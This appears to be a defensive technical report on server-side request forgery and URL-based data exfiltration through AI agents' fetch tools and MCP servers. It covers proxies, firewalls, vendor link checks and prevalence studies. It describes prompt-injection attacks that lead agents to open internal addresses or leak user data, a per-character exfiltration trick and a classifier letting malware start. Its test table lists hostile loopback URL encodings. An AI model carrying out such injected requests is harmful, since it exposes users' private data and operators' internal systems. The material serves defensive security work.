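If the tool sends its requests through a proxy, the proxy normally looks up the host name itself. The tool can check the name beforehand, but the proxy may get a different answer because of rebinding or because it uses another DNS server. A filter in the tool's connection routine checks only the proxy's address.

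This can happen without any change to the tool's code. Many HTTP libraries read proxy settings from environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, so an administrator who sets one for the whole machine may disable the tool's filter by accident.

By default, FastMCP does its own lookup and address filtering. If the operator sets an option to trust the proxy, FastMCP skips both and sends the request through the configured proxy, though it still checks the scheme and host name. If the option is set but no proxy is configured, it refuses the request instead of connecting directly without a filter. Only a proxy with its own rules for destinations can replace the filter. The documentation warns that FastMCP does not verify which destinations the proxy blocks, so an ordinary company proxy may offer no protection against SSRF.

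For requests that need SSRF protection, Docker's agent software uses Docker Desktop's proxy settings only for Docker's own domains. It connects to all other hosts directly, with a filter. Before using the proxy, it looks up the domain name, and if the answer includes a private address, it uses the filtered connection instead. If the lookup takes longer than two seconds, it uses the proxy anyway. That exception would be dangerous for arbitrary websites, but an attacker would need control of a Docker domain to exploit it.

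### Headless browsers and shell commands

Many pages need JavaScript to display their text, so some fetch tools, including mcp-webresearch, use a headless browser, which runs without a window and is controlled by another program. VulnCheck's *mcp webresearch server side request forgery in visit page* reports that mcp-webresearch's `visit_page` tool checked only the protocol, so a prompt injection could make the browser load a page from an internal address and return it to the model.

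An address check before the browser opens the page would stop that attack, but the browser then makes many more requests on its own. It loads images, scripts and frames, and the page's scripts can request more URLs while the page is open. A public page could include an internal page in a frame. The browser's security rules prevent the public page's scripts from reading the frame, but the frame can still appear in a screenshot that the tool takes for the model.

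Developers can usually intercept each request the browser makes and inspect its URL. This catches internal addresses written in the URL, but the browser still resolves hostnames itself after the check, which makes DNS rebinding possible again. wycats therefore sends the headless browser's traffic through a filtering proxy, which makes each connection and can check its address.

An agent that can run shell commands may not need the fetch tool. Codeep checked its agent's curl commands before running them, but the check did not recognize `2130706433` or `0x7f000001` as hosts, and it ignored options that make curl connect to somewhere other than the host in the URL. Codeep now checks or refuses these. But many other programs can open a connection, and an agent that can write and run its own code can open one without them. A filter inside the fetch tool cannot control such an agent, so its network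 access has to be limited from outside its process.

### Exceptions for local development

Developers often need an agent to open a site on their own machine, so many filters have a setting that permits internal addresses. If the setting turns off the whole filter, a developer who wants to test one page also exposes every other internal service.

Some tools allow narrower exceptions. *Safe Fetch MCP Server* has a setting that permits loopback and private addresses but never the metadata service. Codeep lets a page redirect to other local pages if the user typed that page's local address, but it doesn't let public pages redirect to local ones. This works only if the software receives the URL directly from the user, because the tool can't determine who first supplied a URL it gets from the model.

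### Testing the filter

To test a filter, a developer can run a small web server on the loopback address that records every connection, and a DNS server that returns chosen answers for test names. The web server's record is better evidence than the tool's reply, because a tool may report an error after making the request. The tests should pass a complete URL through the whole tool, since the flaws in mcp-fetch and auth-fetch-mcp arose between the URL parser and the filter.

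| Test case | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| A name with only public addresses | Accept |
| A name that resolves to 127.0.0.1 | Refuse |
| A name with one public and one private address | Refuse |
| A name with a public IPv4 address and the IPv6 address `::1` | Refuse |
| A name with no address | Refuse |
| `http://127.1/` and `http://2130706433/` | Refuse |
| `http://[::1]/` and `http://[::ffff:127.0.0.1]/` | Refuse |
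| `http://[64:ff9b::7f00:1]/`, the NAT64 form of 127.0.0.1 | Refuse |
| An address in 100.64.0.0/10 | Refuse |
| `http://169.254.169.254/` with the local exception turned on | Refuse |
| A public page that redirects to loopback | Fetch the first page and refuse the redirect, with no connection to loopback |
| A name that changes from a public address to loopback after the first lookup | Connect only to the public address |
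| The same name, with a proxy set in the environment | Ignore the proxy, or use it only if the operator has marked it as trusted |
| A public page with an image on loopback, in a headless browser | Load the page without the image |

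## Controls outside the fetching code

Every filter in the previous section runs inside the program that makes the request, so one bug or one overlooked download function can defeat it. Operators can also add controls outside that program, using a proxy, network rules and narrower permissions to restrict requests. These controls can cover any code in the agent that opens a connection, including shell commands and programs the model writes.

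### An egress proxy

An egress proxy is a separate program through which all outgoing requests must pass and which enforces the rules on destinations. Smokescreen, from the payment company Stripe, is an open-source example. Stripe sends webhooks, which are automatic notifications to URLs outside the company, and wanted to keep outsiders from using them to scan its internal network. According to Stripe's *Smokescreen*, the project's documentation, a typical request goes through these steps:

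1. The client, here a fetch tool, connects to Smokescreen and presents a certificate. Smokescreen verifies it and reads the client's identity from it.
2. The client sends a `CONNECT` request that names the destination, such as `www.example.com:443`.
3. Smokescreen compares the host name with the list of hosts for that client.
4. Smokescreen looks up the name and refuses the request if the address is not publicly routable or falls in a range that the operator has forbidden.
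5. Smokescreen connects to the address and passes data in both directions.

In an early version of the code, posted by the GitHub user ebroder, one function looks up the hostname, checks the IP address and returns it in numeric form, and the proxy then connects to that address. DNS rebinding fails because there is no second lookup. The proxy also checks redirects to other hosts and images that a headless browser loads from other sites, because each needs a new connection through the proxy. *You should know about Server-Side Request Forgery*, an article from the hosting company Fly.io, recommends this arrangement because application code no longer has to check every URL.

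When the early version refused a request, its error message included the internal address that the hostname resolved to. An agent that repeats such a message can reveal the addresses of internal machines to an attacker, so the fetch tool should return a generic refusal.

The operator can choose one of three policies for each client's host list. "Open" allows everything, "enforce" allows only the listed hosts, and "report" allows everything but warns about unlisted hosts. Fly.io's guide, *Smokescreen*, shows that the log also records the reason for each decision. An operator can therefore start with "report", learn which hosts an agent needs, and then switch to "enforce".

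These lists apply only to the host name as it appears in the request. Under an open policy, a client can reach a forbidden site by using its IP address, so Stripe recommends lists of permitted hosts and separate rules for IP addresses. In 2022, attackers could also bypass the list of forbidden names by adding a dot to the end of a URL or changing its letter case (GCVE, *CVE-2022-24825*), or by putting the host in square brackets (OSV, *CVE-2022-29188*). Stripe fixed these flaws in versions 0.0.3 and 0.0.4. Neither advisory describes a way past the check for internal addresses.

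With `https`, the proxy relays encrypted data, so it can check the host and address but not the path or headers. It therefore cannot detect an injected header or a user's calendar entry in a URL. Some proxies decrypt the traffic, but they then have access to everything the agent sends and receives.

A shared proxy can also give an agent trust it should not have. Stripe's requests to its financial partners go through Smokescreen so that they arrive from a stable set of addresses. If a partner accepts requests because they come from those addresses, an agent behind the same proxy can also make requests that the partner accepts. Sending agents' traffic from a separate address avoids this.

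### Firewall and cluster rules

Code that ignores the proxy setting can bypass the proxy unless direct connections are blocked. A `NO_PROXY` list also lets traffic bypass it, by naming destinations to connect to directly. The example list in the documentation for Convoy, a program that delivers webhooks, includes 10.0.0.0/8 and a cluster's internal names. On a fetch tool, the same list would exempt the addresses that most need blocking.

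A firewall can prevent this by discarding the tool's traffic to every destination except the proxy. It works with the numeric address in each packet, so unusual notations and redirects make no difference. In Kubernetes, a common system for running containers on a cluster of machines, a network policy can do the same. This one lets the fetch tool connect only to the proxy, on Smokescreen's default port:

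```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: fetch-tool-egress
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: fetch-tool
  policyTypes:
    - Egress
  egress:
    - to:
        - podSelector:
            matchLabels:
              app: egress-proxy
      ports:
        - protocol: TCP
          port: 4750
```

A Kubernetes egress policy limits the outgoing connections of a pod, which is a group of containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit. Once an egress policy selects a pod, the pod can make only the outgoing connections that some policy permits. But Kubernetes accepts the policy even if the cluster's network software does not enforce policies, so the operator should test it by attempting a forbidden connection from inside the pod. Policies can only add permissions, so a second, looser policy for the same pod can allow connections that the first was meant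 to block. Policies also don't restrict loopback connections within the pod, or traffic between the pod and the machine it runs on.

The policy also blocks DNS, so the tool needs the proxy's numeric address. Blocking DNS stops the tool from leaking data in the names it looks up. A lookup of `dentist-on-tuesday.example.org` normally reaches the DNS server of whoever owns `example.org`, even if the tool never sends an HTTP request. The proxy can still leak data this way if it looks up any name it receives.

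Cloud firewalls may not cover the metadata service. On AWS, security groups (the usual firewall for rented machines) do not filter traffic to it, so the operator has to block access on the machine itself or turn the service off.

### A network with nothing internal to reach

Firewall rules need upkeep, and a mistake can expose the whole internal network. An operator can reduce that risk by running the fetch tool on a network with no internal services, such as a separate cloud account with no link to the company's network. The tool then cannot reach the payroll database, even if every filter fails. Customers who use a vendor's fetch tool already have this protection for their own services.

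If the agent still needs to run inside the company network, the firewall between that network and the isolated one should let the agent open connections to the fetch tool but block connections from the tool to the agent. The egress proxy should also be on the isolated network, since its filter may have flaws.

The only internal destinations an isolated tool can still reach are the metadata service and programs listening on its own machine. The tool should therefore share its machine or container with as few other programs as possible. On a laptop, a container alone is not enough, because containers can usually reach the home or office network unless the user blocks that access.

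### Few or no cloud credentials

If the fetch tool's machine has no cloud role, the metadata service has no role credentials to return. A tool that reads public pages needs no access to storage or databases, so its machine can often run without a role. If another program on the machine needs one, the role should permit only what that program does, to limit what an attacker can do with stolen credentials. IMDSv2 makes those credentials harder to obtain.

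Even after an operator removes the machine's role, the metadata service can expose passwords, because it also returns the machine's start-up script, where operators sometimes put them. Turning the service off is safer if no program needs it. In a cluster, a pod may also be able to obtain the role of the machine it runs on, so the operator has to check both the pod's role and the machine's.

By default, Kubernetes puts a file containing a token for the Kubernetes API in each pod. A fetch tool that accepts `file` URLs or falls back to local paths can read that file, although an HTTP request to another machine can't. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to `false` stops Kubernetes from adding the file.

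### What the MCP guidance asks of clients

The security guidance for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends some of these controls but requires few of them. The current protocol version is 2026-07-28. The table shows the guidance's requirements and recommendations. In technical standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks advice that a developer may set aside for a good reason.

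| Level | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| MUST | Clients that run on a server | Consider SSRF and adopt suitable defences when fetching login-related URLs |
| MUST | All clients | Accept only `http` and `https` for the login page's URL, and open it without a shell command |
| MUST | Clients that install local MCP servers with one click | Show the complete command and get the user's approval before running it |
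| SHOULD | All clients | Require `https` for login-related URLs in production |
| SHOULD | All clients | Block private, loopback and link-local addresses |
| SHOULD | All clients | Apply the same checks to redirects |
| SHOULD | Operators of clients on servers | Consider an egress proxy, such as Smokescreen |
| SHOULD | Clients that install local MCP servers with one click | Run them in a sandbox with limited access to files and the network |
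| Neither word | All clients | Consider keeping the checked DNS answer for the request itself |

Developers could meet the duty to consider SSRF without blocking any internal addresses, because they choose which defences to use. The duty also does not apply to clients on laptops.

A bigger gap is that the SSRF advice for clients covers the URLs they receive while logging in to an MCP server, not the URLs that a model passes to a fetch tool, so the developer of a fetch server has to apply it by analogy. Syed points out that vulnerable servers don't validate the resolved IP address.

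Model Context Protocol's SSRF advice for clients has not changed from its guidance for the previous version, 2025-11-25, but the newer page adds a warning about authorization servers, which handle logins. Some of them fetch a document from a URL that an unknown client supplies, so a malicious client could direct them to a private administration page. Under a draft of the protocol's specification, these servers SHOULD consider SSRF.

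### OpenAI's link check

OpenAI announced a different kind of control in January 2026. An independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, records public URLs it finds on the web. An agent may load a URL automatically only if that exact URL is in the record. Otherwise, OpenAI's software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

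OpenAI built the check to prevent data exfiltration. A URL that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain a user's private data, and a URL that a model assembled from that user's calendar is probably not in the index. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient, partly because many of them redirect visitors to other sites.

Some data can still leak. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a method that OpenAI acknowledges. An attacker with 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, can have the agent spell out a secret by opening the page for each character in turn. The post suggests caching responses or refusing to open the same URL twice in a session to make this harder.

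OpenAI does not present the check as a defence against SSRF, but it would stop some attempts:

| Attempt | Would the check stop it? |
|---|---|
| A hostile page links to a numeric internal address | Yes, if the index contains only pages that the crawler could load from the public internet |
| A hostile page links to a host name that exists only inside a company | Yes, under the same condition |
| An indexed page redirects to an internal address | Only if the software checks every redirect |
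| The owner of an indexed page points its domain at an internal address | No |
| A user types an internal address | Apparently not, since Embrace The Red understands that URLs in a user's message count as safe |

Changing the domain's address is the most serious of these gaps. An attacker could publish a harmless article at `http://www.example.org/article`, wait for the crawler to record it, and then point the domain's DNS record to an internal machine. The URL would still match the index exactly, but the fetch tool would connect to that machine. The attacker would not need to switch the record quickly, as in DNS rebinding. The fetch tool still needs an address filter or an egress proxy.

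### How Anthropic and Google restrict fetching

Anthropic's fetch tool opens only URLs that are already in the conversation. It also rejects URLs longer than 250 characters, and developers can limit the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default. Limiting URL length and the number of fetches reduces how much data can leave in URLs.

The conversation rule originally allowed the tool to follow links inside fetched pages. In July 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) described an attack that used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following them.

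In *Claude API*, Willison had identified another weakness. Many applications paste text from strangers into the user's message, and the rule then treats any URL in that text as if the user had supplied it. The rule treats URLs in results from the developer's own tools the same way, but Anthropic now offers a setting that excludes URLs found only in those results. Willison considers a list of permitted domains much stronger.

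Even a list of permitted domains can fail if one of the permitted sites accepts data from anyone. Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agents, allows outgoing requests only to certain domains by default, including Anthropic's own. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how the security company PromptArmor made the agent upload a user's files to an attacker-controlled account on Anthropic's domain.

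Google's tool first looks for the page in an internal index and contacts the website only if it isn't there, according to Firebase's *URL context*. When the page comes from the index, the tool makes no new request that an attacker could misdirect. The tool does not support private networks, localhost addresses or tunnelling services, which give a program on a local machine a public address. Google's documentation doesn't explain how the tool enforces this when an ordinary hostname resolves to a private address.

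### Agents that need internal systems

Isolation seems impractical for agents that need internal systems. A support assistant is of little use if it cannot read the company's tickets and wiki. But it doesn't need a tool that can open every internal URL. The developer can provide a separate tool for each system:

```
def read_wiki_page(user, page_number):
    path = "/pages/" + str(int(page_number))
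    return internal_get("https://wiki.example.com" + path,
                        login=user)
```

The tool's code fixes the host and accepts only a page number, so the model cannot send a request to another machine. The tool connects with the user's own login, so an employee cannot use it to read pages they don't have permission to view. The general fetch tool can stay on the isolated network.

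This works well when an agent uses a few known systems, but it is harder when agents write their own code and call internal services directly. In the talk *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)*, Bullen (2026), Stripe's head of AI security, described the second case as unfinished work. Stripe was considering a proxy for all connections out of the agents' sandboxes, with rules for each internal service.

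Separate tools also don't prevent leaks. A planted instruction can make an agent read a wiki page with one tool and send its contents to a public site with another, while both tools work as intended. Bullen argues that such a leak needs private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, and that a company can realistically remove only the last. Stripe identifies its agents by their connections to language models, and developers need an extra review before they can give an agent outside access. Agents that need public information use an OpenAI search service that returns cached results. Bullen admits that Stripe must then trust OpenAI with the search queries, which still leave the company.

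### User approval

A user who approves each request could in principle catch anything the other controls miss, but in practice people stop reading the approval prompts. OpenAI cautions that frequent warnings can train users to click through them, and Bullen notes that users of coding agents get so tired of confirming commands that they turn confirmations off. Stripe tries to reduce these interruptions by grouping requests for approval and by letting agents make reversible changes immediately. Neither method works well for a fetch. The agent usually needs the page before it can continue, so requests are hard to group, and a request cannot be undone once the tool has sent it.

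The user may also lack the information to judge a request, because an approval window typically shows only the URL. Approval is more useful for rare actions with an obvious meaning, such as deleting a customer's account.

Some agents use a classifier instead of a person. Willison (2026) reports an evaluation of "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% for attacks like those in the test. It doesn't establish a limit for other kinds of attack. Willison wants independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could detect a malicious software package if running it were part of a project's test instructions. In other tests he discusses, auto mode let malware start and then, in a few runs, blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. He concludes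 that agents exposed to attackers need a sandbox with restricted network access.

### The controls compared

| Control | Attacks it stops | Attacks it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress proxy | SSRF to internal addresses, including through redirects and DNS rebinding | Leaks to permitted hosts, CRLF injection inside encrypted connections, and code that bypasses the proxy | Another service to run and keep available |
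| Firewall or cluster rules | Direct connections that bypass the proxy | Loopback, leaks through the proxy and, on some clouds, the metadata service | Upkeep and testing |
| Isolated network | SSRF to the company's internal services | Loopback, the metadata service and leaks to public sites | A separate network, and other tools for internal work |
| Few or no cloud credentials | Theft or misuse of the machine's cloud permissions | Access to internal pages, and leaks of data the agent already has | Little for a tool that reads public pages |
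| MCP client guidance, fully applied | SSRF through login-related URLs | URLs that a model gives to a fetch tool | Development work in each client |
| Index of public URLs | Most leaks through newly built URLs, and most links to internal addresses | Secrets spelled out with indexed URLs, indexed domains that now lead to internal addresses, and URLs that users type | A very large index, and warnings for pages not yet in it |
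| Only URLs from the conversation | Leaks through URLs that the model builds | Links that strangers place in messages or tool results | The agent cannot open some useful pages |
| List of permitted domains | Requests to all other hosts | Misuse of permitted sites | The agent cannot browse freely |
| Separate tools for internal systems | Requests to internal hosts that the developer did not choose | Misuse of permitted systems, and leaks through another tool | One tool to build and maintain per system |
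| User approval | Requests that the user recognizes as wrong | Disguised destinations, and requests approved out of habit | Interruptions and delay |

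## How common these flaws are in agent software

Published estimates of how many MCP servers have an SSRF flaw differ by a factor of about a thousand. The security company CloudSEK cites a BlueRock Security analysis that found 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers vulnerable. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, cites an industry figure of up to 30%. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories in May 2026 with their tool VIPER-MCP and confirmed only 106 previously unknown flaws, most of which were not SSRF.

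Both high figures are second-hand, and their meaning depends on what the original analysts counted as vulnerable. VIPER-MCP and two other studies describe their methods in more detail. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live MCP servers, and *ARTEMIS* (Ji, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for SSRF in ordinary web applications.

| Study | Sample | Evidence for a flaw | SSRF result |
|---|---|---|---|
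| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories of MCP servers | A working exploit through an agent | 9 of the 67 flaws with CVE numbers |
| Padilla | 414 live MCP servers | A long delay, or cloud metadata in the response | 29 servers (7%) |
| Ji and colleagues | 250 PHP web applications | A path in the code from user input to a request | 106 flaws |

### Flaws confirmed by a working exploit

VIPER-MCP works in two stages. In the first, it analyses a server's source code to check whether a tool's argument can reach a dangerous function. For SSRF, it looks for functions that send requests, 10 in JavaScript and TypeScript and 84 in Python. If the code validates the URL along a path, VIPER-MCP treats that path as safe. It then identifies which tool contains each remaining path, because a server may offer many similar tools.

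The second stage tests whether someone could exploit the path through an agent. A language model writes a request in plain language, and an agent connected to a running copy of the server tries to carry it out. Monitoring code in the server records what reaches the dangerous function. If the attempt fails, VIPER-MCP rewords the request and tries again. Sun and colleagues counted a flaw as confirmed only if the attack had an observable effect.

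The VIPER-MCP paper's appendix lists the flaws that had received CVE numbers: 34 command injections, 24 path traversals (which reach files outside the permitted directory) and 9 SSRF flaws. SSRF made up 13% of these. If the share was the same among the 39 flaws without CVE numbers, VIPER-MCP found about 14 SSRF flaws in total, or one for every 2,800 repositories. Even if all 39 were SSRF, the total would be 48.

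The true number is almost certainly higher. VIPER-MCP has to start each server in an isolated environment, which can fail if the server depends on an outside service. It examines only tool calls, so it would miss a flaw in login discovery. It may also miss a server that validates URLs badly, such as mcp-fetch-server with CVE-2026-141591, because it stops following a path when it reaches validation.

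Sun and colleagues report that VIPER-MCP found flaws in 120 of 130 servers known to be vulnerable, but 67 of the 130 were included because VIPER-MCP had already found their flaws. The researchers attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that the tool doesn't look for, such as SQL injection. All ten therefore apparently came from the other 63 servers, whose flaws other people had found, which makes the miss rate for those servers 16%. The researchers had managed to run all 63, so the test doesn't measure how many flaws VIPER-MCP misses in servers it can't start.

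### How models change the arguments

Models often rewrote unusual arguments before passing them to a tool. One tool expected a URL containing a numeric project ID but did not check that the ID was a number. When VIPER-MCP's request put a file path in that position, the model replaced it with an ordinary number. In another case, the model escaped the quotation marks that would have let an attacker add a command. VIPER-MCP needed five rounds to exploit the first flaw and eight for the second.

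This gives the server some accidental protection, especially against an attacker who can't see why an attempt failed. VIPER-MCP succeeded on only 77 of the 130 servers when the researchers made it choose at random which earlier request to build on, instead of preferring the most promising one. An attacker who writes a hostile web page normally can't see the agent's tool calls either. But many MCP servers are open source, so the attacker could run a copy and refine the page by testing against it.

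Rewriting probably helps less against SSRF, because an internal address can be a normal URL with nothing for the model to correct. The line breaks needed for CRLF injection look more like a mistake, so a model might remove them, but VIPER-MCP did not test this.

The choice of agent model also made little difference to VIPER-MCP's success. With GPT-5.4-mini writing the requests, it succeeded on 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, depending on which of five models was the agent. In TicketOracle, by contrast, some models carried out every direct attack and others carried out none. One likely reason is that VIPER-MCP kept rewording failed requests until they resembled routine work, while TicketOracle did not adapt its attacks to the models that refused. In addition, most of VIPER-MCP's targets were not SSRF flaws.

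As the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with the attack requests on 83 servers, slightly fewer than the other models, but it mostly refused to write those requests itself, and in that role VIPER-MCP succeeded on at most two servers.

### Why broad scans report higher rates

A static scan examines code without running it, so it counts possible attack paths. Some of those paths are in tools that are meant to fetch any URL. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* describes one in Microsoft's MarkItDown server, which converts documents to Markdown and accepted any web or file address. An attacker could have used it to obtain cloud credentials from an AWS machine that still allowed version 1 of the metadata service, but would have gained much less from an isolated machine with no credentials.

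Whether such a tool counts as vulnerable depends partly on the definition. Sun and colleagues exclude tools designed to perform a privileged operation, such as running any command the user types. By the same reasoning, a tool designed to open any URL might not count, though their list includes a server called `url-download-mcp`. The high rates may therefore be closer to the share of servers that need an address filter, and VIPER-MCP's count is a minimum for flaws attackers can exploit through an agent.

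Scanners also report flaws that aren't there. Sun and colleagues ran two existing MCP scanners on 130 servers in which two experts had found no flaws of this kind. One scanner flagged 56 of them (43%) and the other 32 (25%). At these error rates, a scan could flag a quarter of all servers even if none were vulnerable. The scanners also missed most of the vulnerable servers.

Cankurt got a similar result with 33 local servers in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*. Pattern matching produced 27 detections, of which only six were genuine concerns. Nine of the detections came from a browser-control server and flagged things it was built to do, such as taking screenshots.

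*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) scanned 222 popular MCP servers written in Python and found at least one weakness in 86% of them. This figure covers 51 types of weakness, so it is little guide to how common SSRF is. SSRF was not among the five most common types, while missing authorization checks accounted for 30% of the 15,962 findings. The researchers did not try to exploit the weaknesses.

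TrendAI's *Hunt Them All* shows how much such numbers can shrink under review. An AI agent examined about 19,000 repositories and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent removed obvious errors, which left just over 15,000. The company took a random sample of 2,287, had a third agent check them, and then manually reviewed the 438 that remained. It found that 93 were exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample.

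TrendAI estimated that about 770 repositories were vulnerable by applying this 4.1% to the number of repositories, but the percentage is a share of reported flaws. Applied to the 15,000 reports, it gives about 610 exploitable flaws, in a smaller number of repositories, since the 93 confirmed flaws came from only 68. The third agent may also have discarded some real flaws, which would raise the total. Path traversal was the third most common type, at 19%, so SSRF can't have made up more than that, which is consistent with VIPER-MCP's 13%.

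The TrendAI reviewers also set aside many flaws in servers that run on the user's own machine, because anyone who can contact such a server directly already has more serious access. That reasoning is weaker for agents, because a web page can influence what an agent sends to the server after reading it.

*MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) surveys known threats and defences. Although its subtitle mentions automatic detection, it reports no original scan, so it doesn't help establish how common these flaws are. It does argue that ordinary web flaws should be expected in MCP servers, because the servers work much like the back end of a website and some developers skip input checks to keep their tools flexible.

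### Tests on live servers

Padilla tested MCP servers running on the public internet in July 2026. If a tool accepted a URL, the test gave it the address of a cloud metadata service. It recorded SSRF if the response contained cloud metadata or took at least five seconds longer than a comparison request. The test flagged 29 of 414 servers.

A difference in response time is weak evidence that a server can reach the metadata service. In the published case, the server epwforge took 11.9 seconds to respond, against 0.3 seconds for the comparison request. Padilla concludes that epwforge could reach the metadata service and that its cloud credentials were accessible. But a working metadata service normally answers almost at once, so a timed-out connection would explain the delay at least as well. The delay does suggest that the tool tried to open an internal address without checking it, which is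 a flaw worth fixing.

The test could also miss exposed servers. If a metadata service requires a token, it quickly returns an error without metadata, which meets neither of the test's criteria. Padilla acknowledges that the counts for each type are estimates and that the test's error rates are still unknown.

Many of the 414 servers may not have had a tool that accepts URLs, so the share of URL-accepting tools that open internal addresses could be much higher than 7%. That share would be more useful to someone who runs a fetch tool.

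Padilla tested only servers that required no login, so an attacker could call their tools directly, without going through the operator's model. A cautious model therefore wouldn't protect these servers from such calls.

### SSRF in ordinary web applications

SSRF is also common outside agent software. Ji and colleagues built Artemis, a static scanner for SSRF in PHP applications, and used it to find 106 flaws in 250 applications. Thirty-five of the flaws were new, and developers had confirmed 24 of those.

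Artemis shows that a static scan can be accurate if it accounts for the conditions in the code. It reported 222 vulnerable paths, of which 15 were false alarms. Without its check for impossible or blocking conditions, there would have been 35 false alarms. One of the new flaws was in CommentLuv, which fetched a URL only if it contained `blogspot`. Anyone could bypass this check with a hostname such as `blogspot.example.com` that resolves to an internal address. Half of the flaws came from third-party libraries, so a scanner that checks only PHP's built-in functions would miss many of them.

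The totals don't allow a fair comparison between PHP applications and MCP servers, although dividing them would make SSRF look about a thousand times as common in the PHP applications. VIPER-MCP counted only new flaws, while 71 of those in the PHP applications were already known. It also required a working exploit through an agent, which is a harder test to pass. Ji and colleagues studied whole web applications, which may contain far more code than a small MCP server. The results do show that developers were making this mistake long before they wrote tools for models.

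### Five fixes and a structural explanation

In May 2026, Syed, who also publishes as Syed Anas Mohiuddin, argued that MCP itself encourages SSRF and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. In October, Stanciuc reported that five organizations had since fixed SSRF flaws he had found.

CVE-2026-14540 was a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. According to Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the software cleaned up the values it received but followed redirects without checking where they led. A crafted path could make the intended server redirect the request to an internal address. Hard-coding the host is otherwise a good defence, but it is therefore not enough if the model can choose the path and the tool follows redirects. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity score of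 8.0 out of 10. Google's fix checks IP addresses and protects against DNS rebinding.

A JPMorgan server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the domain against a list of permitted domains, but the other opened any URL. The bank had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched URLs supplied by the caller, so the bank had apparently added the flaw itself. This supports Syed's claim that separate teams make the mistake independently.

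The other three cases are less detailed. Weaviate, which makes a database for AI applications, restricted a setting in its Google module to Google's own hosts. DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, fixed its server for the national open-data platform, and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia also fixed a server. Syed says five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings. Much of this account comes from him, though Google confirms its flaw in its record and credits him with finding it.

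He described the run of fixes as "the moment the May argument stopped being a guess". The cases show that large, well-funded organizations make this mistake and that it doesn't come from one shared library. They can't show how common the mistake is, because he chose which servers to examine and the account omits the number of servers where he found nothing.

Finding SSRF at a bank and a government agency also doesn't show that MCP is the cause. If SSRF is common wherever programs fetch URLs, as Artemis suggests, a determined researcher would find it at both places whether or not MCP makes it more likely. A better test would compare a random sample of MCP tools that accept URLs with similar functions in other software.

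Syed's draft on MCP security, which was due to expire on December 3, 2026, describes a scanner that he had tried only on test servers built to contain the flaws. It leaves tests on real servers to future work. The draft also describes "Protocol Pivoting", in which an attacker moves from one agent to another. A planted instruction makes an agent call an internal service, the agent then delegates a task to a second agent that trusts it, and the second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity. Syed presents this as a subject for further analysis, not as an attack he has observed.

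### Attacks in the wild

Researchers created the exploits in these studies and mostly reported them to the developers. There is much less evidence of attacks by real attackers. In one confirmed case of SSRF, in April 2026, attackers scanned ports through an image-fetching toolkit, but they did not have to mislead a model.

A confirmed attack on agent users came from postmark-mcp, an MCP server package with a backdoor discovered in September 2025. CloudSEK describes it as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. The backdoor was in the server's own code and did not rely on SSRF, so an address filter in a separate fetch tool would not have removed it.

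CISA listed exploitation of Google's flaw as "none" on July 31, 2026, the day the record appeared. It also judged that attackers could automate an attack and that the technical impact could be total.

The number of published vulnerabilities is a poor measure of attacks. CloudSEK counts more than 30 CVEs for MCP software in January and February 2026, but this partly reflects how many researchers had started looking for flaws.

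Attacks on agents may leave few traces. A fetch tool's log may record that it opened an internal page, but not that an instruction in a hostile email led to the request. Logs can also be lost when servers disappear, and in Padilla's study, 193 of 464 servers were gone three days after an earlier scan. Many servers belong to individual developers who have no security contact and may never investigate.

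### CRLF injection

None of these figures measures CRLF injection in agents. VIPER-MCP checks for command injection, path traversal and SSRF. None of Padilla's 34 test modules is named for CRLF injection, and the results have no category for it. A server could pass both sets of tests and still write a line break from a tool's argument into a header.

The flaws in undici and CPython don't show how many agents are exposed. A scanner could measure this by tracing tool arguments to header values, as VIPER-MCP traces them to functions that send requests, and then calling each tool directly with a harmless line break in those arguments. Testing only through an agent could underestimate the rate, because the model might remove the line break before calling the tool.
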